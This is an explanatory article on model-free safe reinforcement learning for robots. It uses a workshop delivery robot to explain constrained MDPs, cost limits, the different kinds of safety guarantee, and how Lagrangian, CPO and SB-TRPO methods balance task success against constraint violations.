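# Task performance and safety guarantees in model-free robot reinforcement learning

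## What is model-free reinforcement learning on a robot, and how are safety limits written into it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Roboticists use it to build controllers for machines whose movements are hard to program by hand, such as four-legged walkers and arms that pick up loose objects. But a robot's errors can break equipment or hurt people, so researchers add safety limits to the learning problem. These limits usually make the robot somewhat slower or less successful at its task. Both the loss in performance and the gain in safety depend on what the limit restricts.

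### A robot in a workshop

One example is a wheeled robot that carries parts from a storeroom to the benches of a workshop where people walk around. Ten times a second, its computer reads the sensors and sets the speeds of the two wheels. The *state* is the whole situation at one step: the robot's position and speed, the location of the bench, and each person's position and direction. The robot may observe only part of the state, since its sensors can't detect a person behind a shelf. The *action* is the pair of wheel speeds. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to actions. During training, the policy is often partly random so that the robot tries different actions in similar situations.

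The *reward* is a number given at each step to score the robot's performance on the task. Suppose the designer gives 10 points for a delivery and a little for each metre of progress towards the bench. An *episode*, or *rollout*, is one run of the policy from start to end. Here it is one delivery attempt, which ends when the part arrives or after 1,000 steps (100 seconds).

In reinforcement learning, the robot isn't told which action was right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer. A robot that goes the wrong way round a pillar gets no correction at the pillar, but half a minute later it delivers its part late. The robot therefore has to maximise the *return*, the total reward from now on. Many methods shrink distant rewards with a *discount factor* γ slightly below 1, multiplying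 a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the reward for a delivery 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.37, and for one 600 steps away by about 0.002.

### What "model-free" means

A model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For example, it might predict where a robot and a nearby person will be after the robot's wheels turn. A model-based method learns such a function, or receives one from an engineer, and uses it to look ahead. A model-free method updates its policy without one. It runs the policy, records the states, actions and rewards, and increases the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. Many model-free methods also train a second network, a critic, which estimates the return that follows a given action but does not predict where people will be.

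The term "model-free" causes much confusion because it describes only the update rule, not the whole process by which a robot gets its controller. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most existing systems all the learning happens in a simulator or on a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. A common recipe, which the paper describes as especially successful for walking robots, runs many simulated copies of the robot in parallel, randomly varies the physical parameters between copies, and trains the policy with a model-free algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The process therefore depends on a model, the simulator, even though PPO itself has none.

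*Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), which trains a controller on simulated flight, rightly counts a learner as model-free if it only samples the simulated dynamics and does not analyze the program that generates them. The finished policy is still fitted to that program. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the workshop robot will brake too late, and nothing in the learning algorithm prevents this.

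In tests by As and colleagues on three machines, policies trained in simulation solved the simulated tasks but did worse on the hardware. A robot arm found a cube and moved towards it but often failed to grasp and lift it, and a small race car that parked correctly in simulation often overshot the spot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) adds that a policy may score well in simulation because it exploits the simulator's mistakes. So even when the algorithm is model-free, a safety claim about a workshop robot trained this way depends partly on how realistically the simulated people walk.

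Some methods fall between pure model-free and model-based learning. *C-STEP* (2026) places its safe-learning method for mobile robots there, which seems fair. The method needs no equations for the dynamics, but it does need a simulator that it can query for short trajectories to judge how safe a state is.

### Writing the limit down

The obvious way to make the workshop robot careful is to keep the 10 points for a delivery and deduct w points for every step the robot spends within half a metre of a person. But w is hard to choose. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety before training has run. If w is too small, the robot scores higher by cutting through a group of people whenever that saves enough time. If w is too large, the robot may learn to stay in the storeroom.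 Even a penalty that eventually produces a careful robot does not keep it careful while it learns.

The standard alternative keeps two separate accounts. A *Markov decision process* is the mathematical description of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds a second number at each step, the *cost*, and a ceiling on its total:

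maximise E[ Σ rₜ ]  subject to  E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, cₜ is the cost, and the sums run over one episode. E is the average over all episodes the policy might produce, which vary with people's movements, the starting point and the policy's own randomness. The number d is the *cost limit*. In the workshop, cₜ is 1 at any step when the robot is within half a metre of a person, and 0 otherwise. A designer can also set several costs, each with its own limit, such as one for people and one for shelves. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that linear programming solves the problem when the number of states is finite and the dynamics are known. Neither condition holds for a robot among people, so learning is used instead.

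Suppose d = 25. At ten steps a second, the robot may then spend an average of 2.5 seconds per delivery too close to someone. A policy that spends 2.5 seconds too close on every trip meets this limit, as does one that keeps its distance on 39 trips out of 40 and spends all 100 seconds of the fortieth too close. A *constraint violation* is an event in which the robot breaks the stated safety limit, here by coming within half a metre of someone, so both policies produce violations while satisfying the CMDP. (Some of the literature, including Ray and colleagues, uses "violation" to mean the amount by which the average cost exceeds d. In what follows, a policy whose average cost is too high *exceeds the cost limit*.) Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place this average-cost limit in the weakest of three levels of safety, below limits that must hold with a set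 probability and limits that must always hold.

The same limit d can mean something quite different depending on whether costs are discounted. Ray and colleagues add up an episode's costs without discounting, whereas Achiam and colleagues discount them like rewards. With γ = 0.99, a near miss one minute into the trip adds only about 0.2% of its cost to the discounted sum, so a policy that is careful at first and reckless later can look very safe.

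The formula also doesn't help if the cost is wrong. If a designer counts only physical contact, the robot can pass a hand's breadth from people at full speed without penalty. Ray and colleagues address the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that people's judgements can train a cost function just as they can train a reward function. They also conjecture that a rule against striking humans should carry over from one task to the next, while a reward for assembling one product will not. This is plausible, but someone must still decide what counts as too close.

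### Safe at what time?

The CMDP defines what an acceptable policy is, but not when the robot must have one. People may want safety at three different times.

A robot can violate its safety limits during training. Achiam and colleagues give the example of a factory arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, damages itself or the plant, or injures someone working nearby. Each violation can put people and equipment at risk if the robot learns on the real workshop floor, but harms nobody if it learns in a simulator.

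Safety can also be measured after training, under the same conditions. Engineers freeze the policy, run it for many more episodes in the same workshop or simulator, and average the cost. Most published safety figures come from such tests.

Conditions drift during deployment. For example, the night shift walks different routes, someone polishes the floor, or a forklift appears. The average in the CMDP covers the training conditions, which the workshop no longer matches.

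Success at one of these times implies little about the others. A robot can end up with a careful policy after thousands of collisions, and a robot trained entirely in simulation can hit a person once it is deployed. Brunke and colleagues want safety both for the finished policy, because certification of machines that work near humans depends on it, and during learning, because broken hardware is expensive. They also state that any guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

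### Efficient at what?

"Task efficiency" also has several meanings. It can mean the success rate (the share of episodes in which the part arrives), the average reward, or the time per delivery. A robot that waits for everyone to pass might deliver 99% of its parts in 80 seconds each, while one that waits less might deliver 95% in 45 seconds. Which one gets more reward depends on how the designer weighted lateness against failure. Reward can even rise without any deliveries, since a robot that drives up to the bench and stops just short of it still gets the reward for progress.

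Sample efficiency describes how many trials the algorithm needs before the policy works well. This is separate from how quickly the trained robot does its task, such as lifting a cube, and a safety limit can slow the learning or the task without affecting the other. As and colleagues favour off-policy methods for real robots because these reuse old data, which often cuts the experience needed by about a factor of ten. In their experiments, the arm that had fumbled the cube succeeded almost every time after roughly ten minutes of further training on the hardware, including resets. A person was still there to reset the robot and keep things safe.

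### The usual tests

Most comparisons of safe-learning methods use simulated benchmarks. The best known began with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists it among the most popular public benchmarks in the field. Ray and colleagues built it with three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot has three tasks: moving to a marked spot (Goal), pressing the highlighted button (Button), and pushing a box to a target (Push). When the robot succeeds, a new target appears, and it continues until the episode ends.

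The floor is cluttered with things to avoid, in a new random layout each time:

| Element | What it is | What earns a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground, with no physical barrier | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that stands for a fragile object | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | One of several, of which one is the current target | Pressing a wrong one |
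| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

By default, the cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues merge all the elements into a single cost, so grazing a vase counts as much as running into a gremlin. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, which allows unsafe interactions on 2.5% of steps. Ray and colleagues chose this limit because Safety Gym leaves it to the user. Point and Car train for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. At ten steps a second, the workshop robot would need more than eleven days of uninterrupted driving to complete 10 million steps and almost four months to complete 100 million.

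The suite has 18 environments with unsafe elements and nine without. It scores safety at two of the three times when safety may matter. The average cost per episode measures the safety of the current policy, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost divided by all the steps taken since training began, measures safety during learning. The suite doesn't score safety during deployment because it has no setting in which to deploy a policy.

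*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after the software linking it to its physics engine stopped receiving updates in 2021. It kept the three robots and added a race car, a four-legged "ant" and new tasks. In the Velocity tasks, simulated walkers and runners earn reward by moving faster but must stay within a speed limit. In another group of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and a cost arises whenever a forefinger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way, although it can move 20 degrees.

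Ji and colleagues also kept the limit of 25. In their results, ordinary PPO, trained on reward alone, exceeds that limit, with an average cost per episode of about 48 when Point does the Goal task among a few hazards and about 159 when the hazards are denser.

That Goal task with moving obstacles added would be the closest task in either suite to the workshop, but it still differs because a gremlin is a simple moving object, while a person may stop, step back or reach for the part. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully integrated safety constraints for work alongside humans, and that results from their simulated tasks may transfer poorly to real safety-critical machines.

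## What different claims does the phrase "safety guarantee" cover?

In the benchmarks just described, a policy counts as safe if its average cost stays at or below 25. An engineer certifying a machine may instead want to know that it will never touch anyone. Researchers use "guarantee" for both claims and for many in between, so the word means little without the rest of the claim.

### Three levels of safety

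Brunke and colleagues define their three levels of safety with formulas. Let gₖ be a number calculated at step k that is zero or negative whenever the robot respects the limit. In the workshop, gₖ could be half a metre minus the distance to the nearest person.

| Level | Requirement | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| III: guaranteed | gₖ ≤ 0 at every step k | The robot never comes within half a metre of a person |
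| II: with probability p | Pr(gₖ ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step k | At any given step, the robot keeps its distance with probability at least p |
| I: encouraged | gₖ ≤ ε, with a penalty on ε ≥ 0; or E[ Σ cₖ ] ≤ d | Coming closer loses points; or the average number of unsafe steps per delivery is at most d |

Level III is a *hard constraint*, and Level II becomes one when p = 1. At Level I, ε is the amount by which the robot may break the limit. If ε is 0.2, the robot may come to within 30 centimetres of someone, but it incurs a penalty that disappears only when ε is zero. Even an algorithm that solves the CMDP perfectly only encourages safety in this Level I sense. One robot can combine several levels. For example, motor limits are typically hard, while position limits may be soft.

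A hard constraint cannot always be met. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires its limit to hold at every step, but it assumes that the next state follows exactly from the present state and action. People in a workshop are less predictable. If random disturbances have no maximum size, a large enough one can always push the robot past a limit on its position, whatever the controller does. Stricter limits also tend to reduce the reward (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*).

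A guarantee that "always" holds can allow some unsafe behavior. One of the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues compare requires the total cost of an episode to stay within a budget with probability 1. With a budget of 25, the robot could still spend 2.5 seconds too close to someone on every delivery.

### The parts of a guarantee

A complete claim about the workshop robot might be: "During a delivery of at most 1,000 steps, the trained policy comes within half a metre of a person with probability at most 1%, provided that people move as they do in the simulator." This specifies the event to avoid, the horizon (how long the claim lasts), the probability and what it is a probability of, when the claim applies (here, after training), and the assumptions. If any of these is missing, readers can't tell how safe the robot is.

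Two papers can use the same name for their constraint but limit the probability of different events. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) limits the probability that an episode's total discounted cost exceeds a budget. Other researchers limit the probability that any violation occurs. If a robot gets too close to someone for ten steps on every delivery, a violation occurs every time, but with a cost of 1 per step and a budget of 25, the total never exceeds the budget.

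The time horizon of a guarantee matters just as much. Suppose the robot completes 99% of its deliveries without a violation and makes 100 deliveries per shift. If the deliveries are independent, only about 37% of shifts pass without a violation.

### Per step or per episode

The Level II formula applies to each step separately, so a robot can satisfy it with a high probability at every step and still be likely to violate the constraint during an episode. Suppose the robot keeps its distance with probability 99.9% at each step. If the steps were independent, it would get through 1,000 of them without a violation with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 99% per episode, it would need about 99.999% per step.

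Real steps aren't independent, because a robot that is too close to someone now will probably still be a tenth of a second later. A safety rate of 99.9% per step is therefore compatible with almost any rate per episode. If every episode contains exactly one unsafe step, at a random time, no episode is safe. If one episode in a thousand is unsafe from start to finish and the rest have no violations, 99.9% of episodes are safe.

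Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, avoid this problem by defining safety over the whole run:

Pr(the state is safe at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the highest failure probability the designer accepts. Below, *chance constraint* means a limit of this kind, and *safety probability* means the share of episodes with no violations.

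An average cost is even less informative about the safety probability. The two policies described earlier both have an average cost of 25, but the one that comes too close on every trip has a safety probability of zero, while the one that comes too close on one trip in 40 has a safety probability of 97.5%.

Trained policies have very uneven costs across episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran policies for 100 episodes each on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and averaged the ten most costly episodes. This estimates the *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, here a tenth. On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, CPO (the constrained policy optimisation algorithm of Achiam and colleagues) had an average cost of 19, which meets the limit of 25. But its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, so the rest must have averaged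 less than 6. In all nine combinations of algorithm and task that Tetteh and Fleming tested, the worst tenth averaged more than 25.

### Converting one limit into another

A low enough limit on expected cost does imply a chance constraint. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. The *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality, states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to the steps of an episode, it gives:

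Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ Pr(step 1 is unsafe) + Pr(step 2 is unsafe) + … = E[N]

The last equality holds because each step adds 1 to N when it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds its probability of being unsafe. If the robot averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, at most 1% of episodes contain a violation, even if the steps are not independent.

The usual benchmark limit is far too high for this bound to help. With E[N] = 25, the bound on the violation probability is 25, which is true of every probability. Any limit of 1 or more allows a violation in every episode.

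A policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the expected-cost limit, because an unsafe episode may contain many unsafe steps. Suppose one episode in 100 is unsafe for all of its 1,000 steps and the others have no violations. The violation probability is 1%, but the average cost per episode is 10, a thousand times the limit of 0.01. A designer who uses the expected-cost limit in place of the chance constraint would reject this policy even though it satisfies the chance constraint.

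Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much reward this substitution can lose. Let P* be the best reward under the chance constraint and P̂ the best reward under the stricter expected-cost limit. For episodes that run from step 0 to step T, they prove that

P̂ ≤ P* ≤ P̂ + λδT/(T + 1)

The number λ measures how fast the reward rises as the expected-cost limit is relaxed, with safety expressed as the average share of safe steps. If λ were 200 points and δ were 0.01, the designer would lose at most about 2 points, a fifth of the reward for one delivery. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any behaviour, which a neural network can only approximate. λ also depends on δ and is large when the constraint is hard to satisfy, so the loss may be large in those cases.

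The main reason to constrain expected cost, rather than use the chance constraint directly, is that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so standard algorithms can handle both. A chance constraint depends on the whole episode. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for adjusting a policy to satisfy one, but the training signal can still be poor. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that learning tended to stall when they scored each episode only as safe or unsafe, possibly because that signal carries so little information. They trained their robots with a cost at each step instead.

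For some dangers, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) consider failures from which the robot can't recover during the episode, such as a fall, and count each failure once. N is then either 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of failure. The same would be true in the workshop if each delivery ended the first time the robot came too close to someone. The benchmarks, however, generally let the episode continue and keep adding up the cost.

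The limits are also equivalent when set to zero. Because costs can't be negative, their average is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero.

Under a chance constraint, a policy can exploit the permitted failures to improve its performance. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that violate the constraint because doing so lowers the task cost, a performance measure where lower is better. In the simplest test environment, a standard controller's unsafe runs had an average task cost of 0.96, against 16.38 for its safe runs. The proposed remedy is to optimise performance only over the runs that satisfy the constraint, which raised the average task cost of unsafe runs to 6.85. The published averages imply that around 40% of runs were unsafe under either controller, far more than would be acceptable around people. But the incentive remains even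 if only 1% of runs may fail, because once a robot has violated the constraint, further violations in the same episode don't count, whereas an expected-cost limit counts every unsafe step.

### What discounting does to the claim

So far, every unsafe step has counted equally. Under a limit on discounted cost with γ = 0.99, a violation at step 1,000 has a weight of only about 0.00004.

Wagener and colleagues interpret the discounted limit as a weighted average of the failure probabilities over all horizons, with short horizons weighted most. This definition is legitimate but can be misleading. For example, a robot that always falls at step 500, 50 seconds into a delivery, has a discounted failure probability of only about 0.7%, so it satisfies a limit of 1%.

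Mestres and colleagues work out what a discounted limit implies about the whole episode. They set the limit so that, without discounting, the robot would average at most δ unsafe steps from step 0 to step T. With discounting, the limit becomes

E[ Σ γᵗ Uₜ ] ≤ (δ/(T + 1)) Σ γᵗ

where Uₜ is 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. No step has a weight below γᵀ, so dividing the discounted sum by γᵀ gives at least the full expected number of unsafe steps. The union bound then gives:

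Pr(any violation) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ)

Without discounting, κ is 1 and the original claim holds. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.9999, κ is about 1.05, so a 1% target guarantees a violation probability of at most about 1.05%. But with γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300 and the bound is about 23, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The same happens with Mestres and colleagues' settings for a humanoid robot. Episodes last 10 seconds at 50 steps a second, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. This makes κ about 30 and the bound about 3, which doesn't guarantee the safety they observe, though that safety may be real. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the observed safety, and explain that they use discounting because training works better with it.

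A designer can restore the exact guarantee by dividing the permitted δ by κ. For 1,000 steps, γ = 0.99 and a 1% target, the permitted average falls from one unsafe step in 100,000 to about one in 230 million. Paternain and colleagues prove a similar result for robots that run indefinitely. Their tightened limit guarantees safety with probability 1 − δ up to a time chosen in advance, but does not cover later times.

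### Two different probabilities

Many theorems hold "with high probability", and this probability often refers to the learning process rather than to the robot's episodes.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the difference clearly in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their model-based method draws many plausible models of the robot's dynamics and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the method selects has an expected cost of at most d. The probability covers chance in learning, such as which data the robot collects and which models the computer draws. The expected cost is a separate average, over starting points and disturbances during an episode, so the limit is, as they write, "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d".

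For example, take δ = 0.025 and d = 25. If many workshops each trained a robot this way, we would expect at least 95% of them to get only policies whose average cost is within the limit. But each of those robots could still come too close to someone on every delivery.

Lu and Yi use separate symbols for the two probabilities. In their theorem, learning succeeds with probability at least 1 − ζ, and if it does, the resulting policy exceeds its cost budget in at most a fraction δ of runs. With ζ = 5% and δ = 1%, a newly trained robot exceeds the budget on its first run with probability at most about 6%. The 1% applies to each run, but the 5% applies only once, to training. If training fails, the robot may exceed the budget on every run. If a company copies one policy to 1,000 robots, the 1% limit is guaranteed for all of them or for none, so adding robots doesn't average out the risk of failed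 training.

A guarantee that holds with some probability over learning can also weaken as training continues. The guarantee for RSGF-RL, the training algorithm of Mestres and colleagues, permits a probability of failure that grows in proportion to the number of policy updates.

### When the claim applies, and what it assumes

Wachi and colleagues record whether published algorithms have a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence, both or neither. They list neither guarantee for CPO or for PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty for unsafe behavior as it learns. A guarantee after convergence applies to the policy that training eventually settles on, but engineers may have to stop training before then. Methods that learn only from recorded data are safe during training because the robot doesn't move.

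The word "deployment" can also be misleading. Wagener and colleagues guarantee safety both in training, when a backup policy overrides risky actions, and in deployment, when the trained policy runs without the backup. But they assume the environment stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes such as a newly polished floor.

The table sets out the parts of three such guarantees.

| Source | What the theorem limits | Horizon | Probability over | When it applies | Main assumptions |
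|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignola and colleagues | Expected total cost | One episode | Learning | Every training episode and the final policy | Bell-curve disturbances; a starting model with a known maximum error; a policy that is safe under every model within that error |
| Lu and Yi | Probability that total discounted cost exceeds a budget | An endless run, discounted | Learning and runs, separately | The final policy | Finitely many states and actions; samples available from any of them; few possible next states; a planner that solves the constrained problem |
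| Wagener and colleagues | Probability of entering an unsafe state | A discounted average of horizons | Runs | Training with the backup policy, and the final policy without it | No recovery from unsafe states; a backup policy that is safe from the start; near-optimal learning |

Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. An engineer can tell whether a fall ends the episode, but would find it much harder to justify assuming a known maximum error for a model of people walking around a workshop. Vignola and colleagues need such a maximum because certifying any policy as safe before trying it requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics.

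Experiments may also use methods that the accompanying theorem does not cover. Vignola and colleagues prove their result for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts how the robot will move and how uncertain each prediction is. On a real remote-controlled race car, they instead used a group of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, starting from recorded drives. The car's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training in all three repetitions, which is encouraging evidence that the approach works on hardware.

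## How do model-free methods trade task success against constraint violations?

Once a designer has set a safety limit, the training algorithm has to find a policy that meets it while losing as little task success as possible. Model-free algorithms do this in several ways, and the policies they produce for the same task and limit can differ widely in both safety and success.

### Two routes through the workshop

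Suppose the workshop robot has only two routes for delivering a part (the numbers here are invented). The fast route cuts through the aisle where people work. The robot delivers in time on 95% of these trips, but on 8% it commits a violation by coming within half a metre of someone. The slow route follows the outside wall, where the robot delivers in time on only 80% of trips but commits a violation on 1%. Each trip counts as at most one violation, so the average cost per trip equals the probability of a violation.

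The designer sets a limit of 3%. The fast route exceeds it and the slow route stays well below it. A policy can also choose at random where the routes divide, taking the fast one with probability p. It uses up the limit exactly when

8p + 1(1 − p) = 3, so p = 2/7

The robot then succeeds on (2/7) × 95 + (5/7) × 80 = 84.3% of trips. Moving from the slow route to the fast one raises the success rate by 15 percentage points and the violation rate by 7, so success rises by about 2.1 points for each extra point of violations. This rate is the *Lagrange multiplier* of the constraint, written λ.

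The mixed policy meets the limit only on average. On two trips in seven, the people in the aisle face a risk of 8%. If the designer meant that no trip should carry a risk above 3%, the robot must always take the slow route, and its success rate falls to 80%.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest method deducts a fixed penalty w for each violation and trains on the combined score. If w is measured in points of success per point of violations, the fast route scores 95 − 8w and the slow route 80 − w. The fast route scores higher at w = 2 (79 to 78), but the slow route scores higher at w = 2.3 (77.7 to 76.6), so a small change in the penalty moves the violation rate from 8% to 1%. No penalty reliably gives 3%, because a mixture of the two routes is optimal only at w = 15/7, where every mixture has the same score.

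Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned high reward but violated the safety constraint very heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed penalties between 0.3 and 1,000 to find the largest that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. In one task, CarGoal, even the smallest penalty failed to keep the return above that threshold.

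A penalty is easier to set if it applies only to the excess over the limit. In the workshop, the score would be the success rate minus w × max(0, violation rate − 3). Taking the fast route more often raises the score by 2.1 per percentage point of violations below the limit and changes it by 2.1 − w per point above the limit. Any w greater than 2.1 therefore makes the score highest at a violation rate of exactly 3%.

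In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues apply this kind of penalty to the future cost that a critic predicts in each state. In their test with a four-legged robot under a speed limit, the learning curves were almost identical once the penalty was large enough, but the policy still broke the limit on about 5% of steps. They attribute such failures partly to errors in the learned estimates. Their full method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), also corrects each action before the robot carries it out, which reduced violations to 0.6% of steps.

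### An adjustable price

Lagrangian methods search for the right price during training. They combine reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy, J_r its expected total reward, J_c its expected total cost and d the cost limit. Training alternates between two updates. First, the algorithm changes the policy to increase L at the current λ. It usually relies on two critics for this, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard arrangement: one estimates future reward and the other future cost. Second, it changes the price:

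λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

where α is a small step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

In the two-route workshop, λ rises by 5α after each update on the fast route, since 8 − 3 = 5, and falls by 2α after each update on the slow one. These changes balance when two updates in seven use the fast route, which is the right mixture. However, the mixture is spread across training, and the designer has to deploy a single policy, whose violation rate is either 8% or 1%. Neural-network policies change more gradually, but their constraint costs also swing.

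Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the fact that the Lagrangian L is linear in the multiplier λ when the policy is held fixed. The exact solution for λ therefore jumps from zero to its largest permitted value when the cost rises above the limit. Small gradient steps avoid this jump, but λ and the policy can still oscillate because each changes in response to the other.

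In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that the usual λ update is what control engineers call *integral control*, which responds to the sum of past errors. This makes λ keep rising for as long as constraint violations are above the limit, so by the time they come down, λ has overshot and the policy becomes too cautious. Stooke and colleagues add one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how fast violations are changing. These terms damp the swings, and the method set a new best result on Safety Gym at the time. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that also estimates disturbances and includes the classic and PID updates as special cases.

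Damping can also have a drawback. Yu and colleagues consider a simple remedy, a quadratic term that sets λ to k × (cost − d) above the limit and to zero below it. λ then responds smoothly, but it can be positive only while the policy exceeds the limit. In the workshop with k = 10, holding λ at 2.1 would require the violation rate to stay at about 3.2%. Their own method therefore adds a second signal, an average cost that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, so that λ can rise before the ordinary average cost reaches the limit. They tested the method on HASARD, a benchmark where the policy sees only first-person images. In 6 of 18 settings, it earned a higher average reward than the human baseline and stayed within the cost budget.

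The starting value of λ also matters. Achiam and colleagues started λ at zero in most of their runs. One simulated robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update, and then its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. On two tasks with a simpler robot, a point mass, starting λ at 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. *SHAPO* (2026) also finds that the initial multiplier affects the balance between return and cost. Zhang and colleagues found that performance can collapse when λ's step size, α, is too large, and they recommend setting it far below the policy's learning rate.

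Setting the cost limit d to zero makes these problems worse. The cost J_c can't be negative, so J_c − d never falls below zero and the multiplier λ can never decrease. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, observe that the starting value of λ then largely determines the result, and that a low value can allow unsafe behaviour while a high one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

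Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep the policy close to the cost limit throughout training. Each update has four steps.

1. The algorithm runs the current policy and estimates how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost.
2. It considers only policies inside a *trust region*, whose action probabilities differ little from the current ones. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the states the robot visits. Estimates made from the current policy's data become unreliable outside this region.
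3. Among these policies, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is at most d. If none qualifies, it takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores reward.
4. It shortens the step if the data show that the new policy would break the constraint.

Step 3 recalculates λ at every update, so it can't lag behind the policy. A theorem bounds how far one update can exceed the limit, but the practical algorithm only approximates the update in the theorem. In simulation, CPO kept the constraint cost close to the limit on every task, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often missed it in either direction.

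The recovery step is harmless if the policy seldom needs it. But with a limit of zero, almost any untrained policy starts above the limit and may stay there for a long time. Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which this keeps the reward permanently low. In a workshop version of this example, the delivery bench is in a side room. Once inside, the robot can turn left, which is safe and completes the delivery, or right, where it may hit someone. The best policy always enters and turns left.

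An untrained policy sometimes turns right, so entering the room adds to the expected cost. CPO's updates therefore never raise the probability of entering. They also never reduce the probability of a right turn to zero, because that would require an infinite KL divergence. If the untrained robot enters the room on 10% of trips, CPO can never earn more than 10% of the available reward.

### SB-TRPO

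Wagner and colleagues' alternative, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), aims for zero cost but demands less at each update. It first finds the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region. It then requires only a fraction β of that reduction, called the *safety bias*, and maximises reward subject to this requirement:

J_c(new) ≤ J_c(old) − β × (largest possible reduction)

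With β = 1, the algorithm is CPO with a limit of zero, including CPO's recovery step. If β is below 1, some of the permitted policy change is left over, and the algorithm can use it to make right turns in the side room rarer instead of making the robot avoid the room.

In practice, the algorithm calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then blends them. Suppose the cost step would lower the expected cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. With β = 0.75, the blend must lower the cost by 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. It is therefore five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step, since (5/6) × 2 − (1/6) × 1 = 1.5. If the reward step lowered the cost by 1.5 or more, the algorithm would use it alone.

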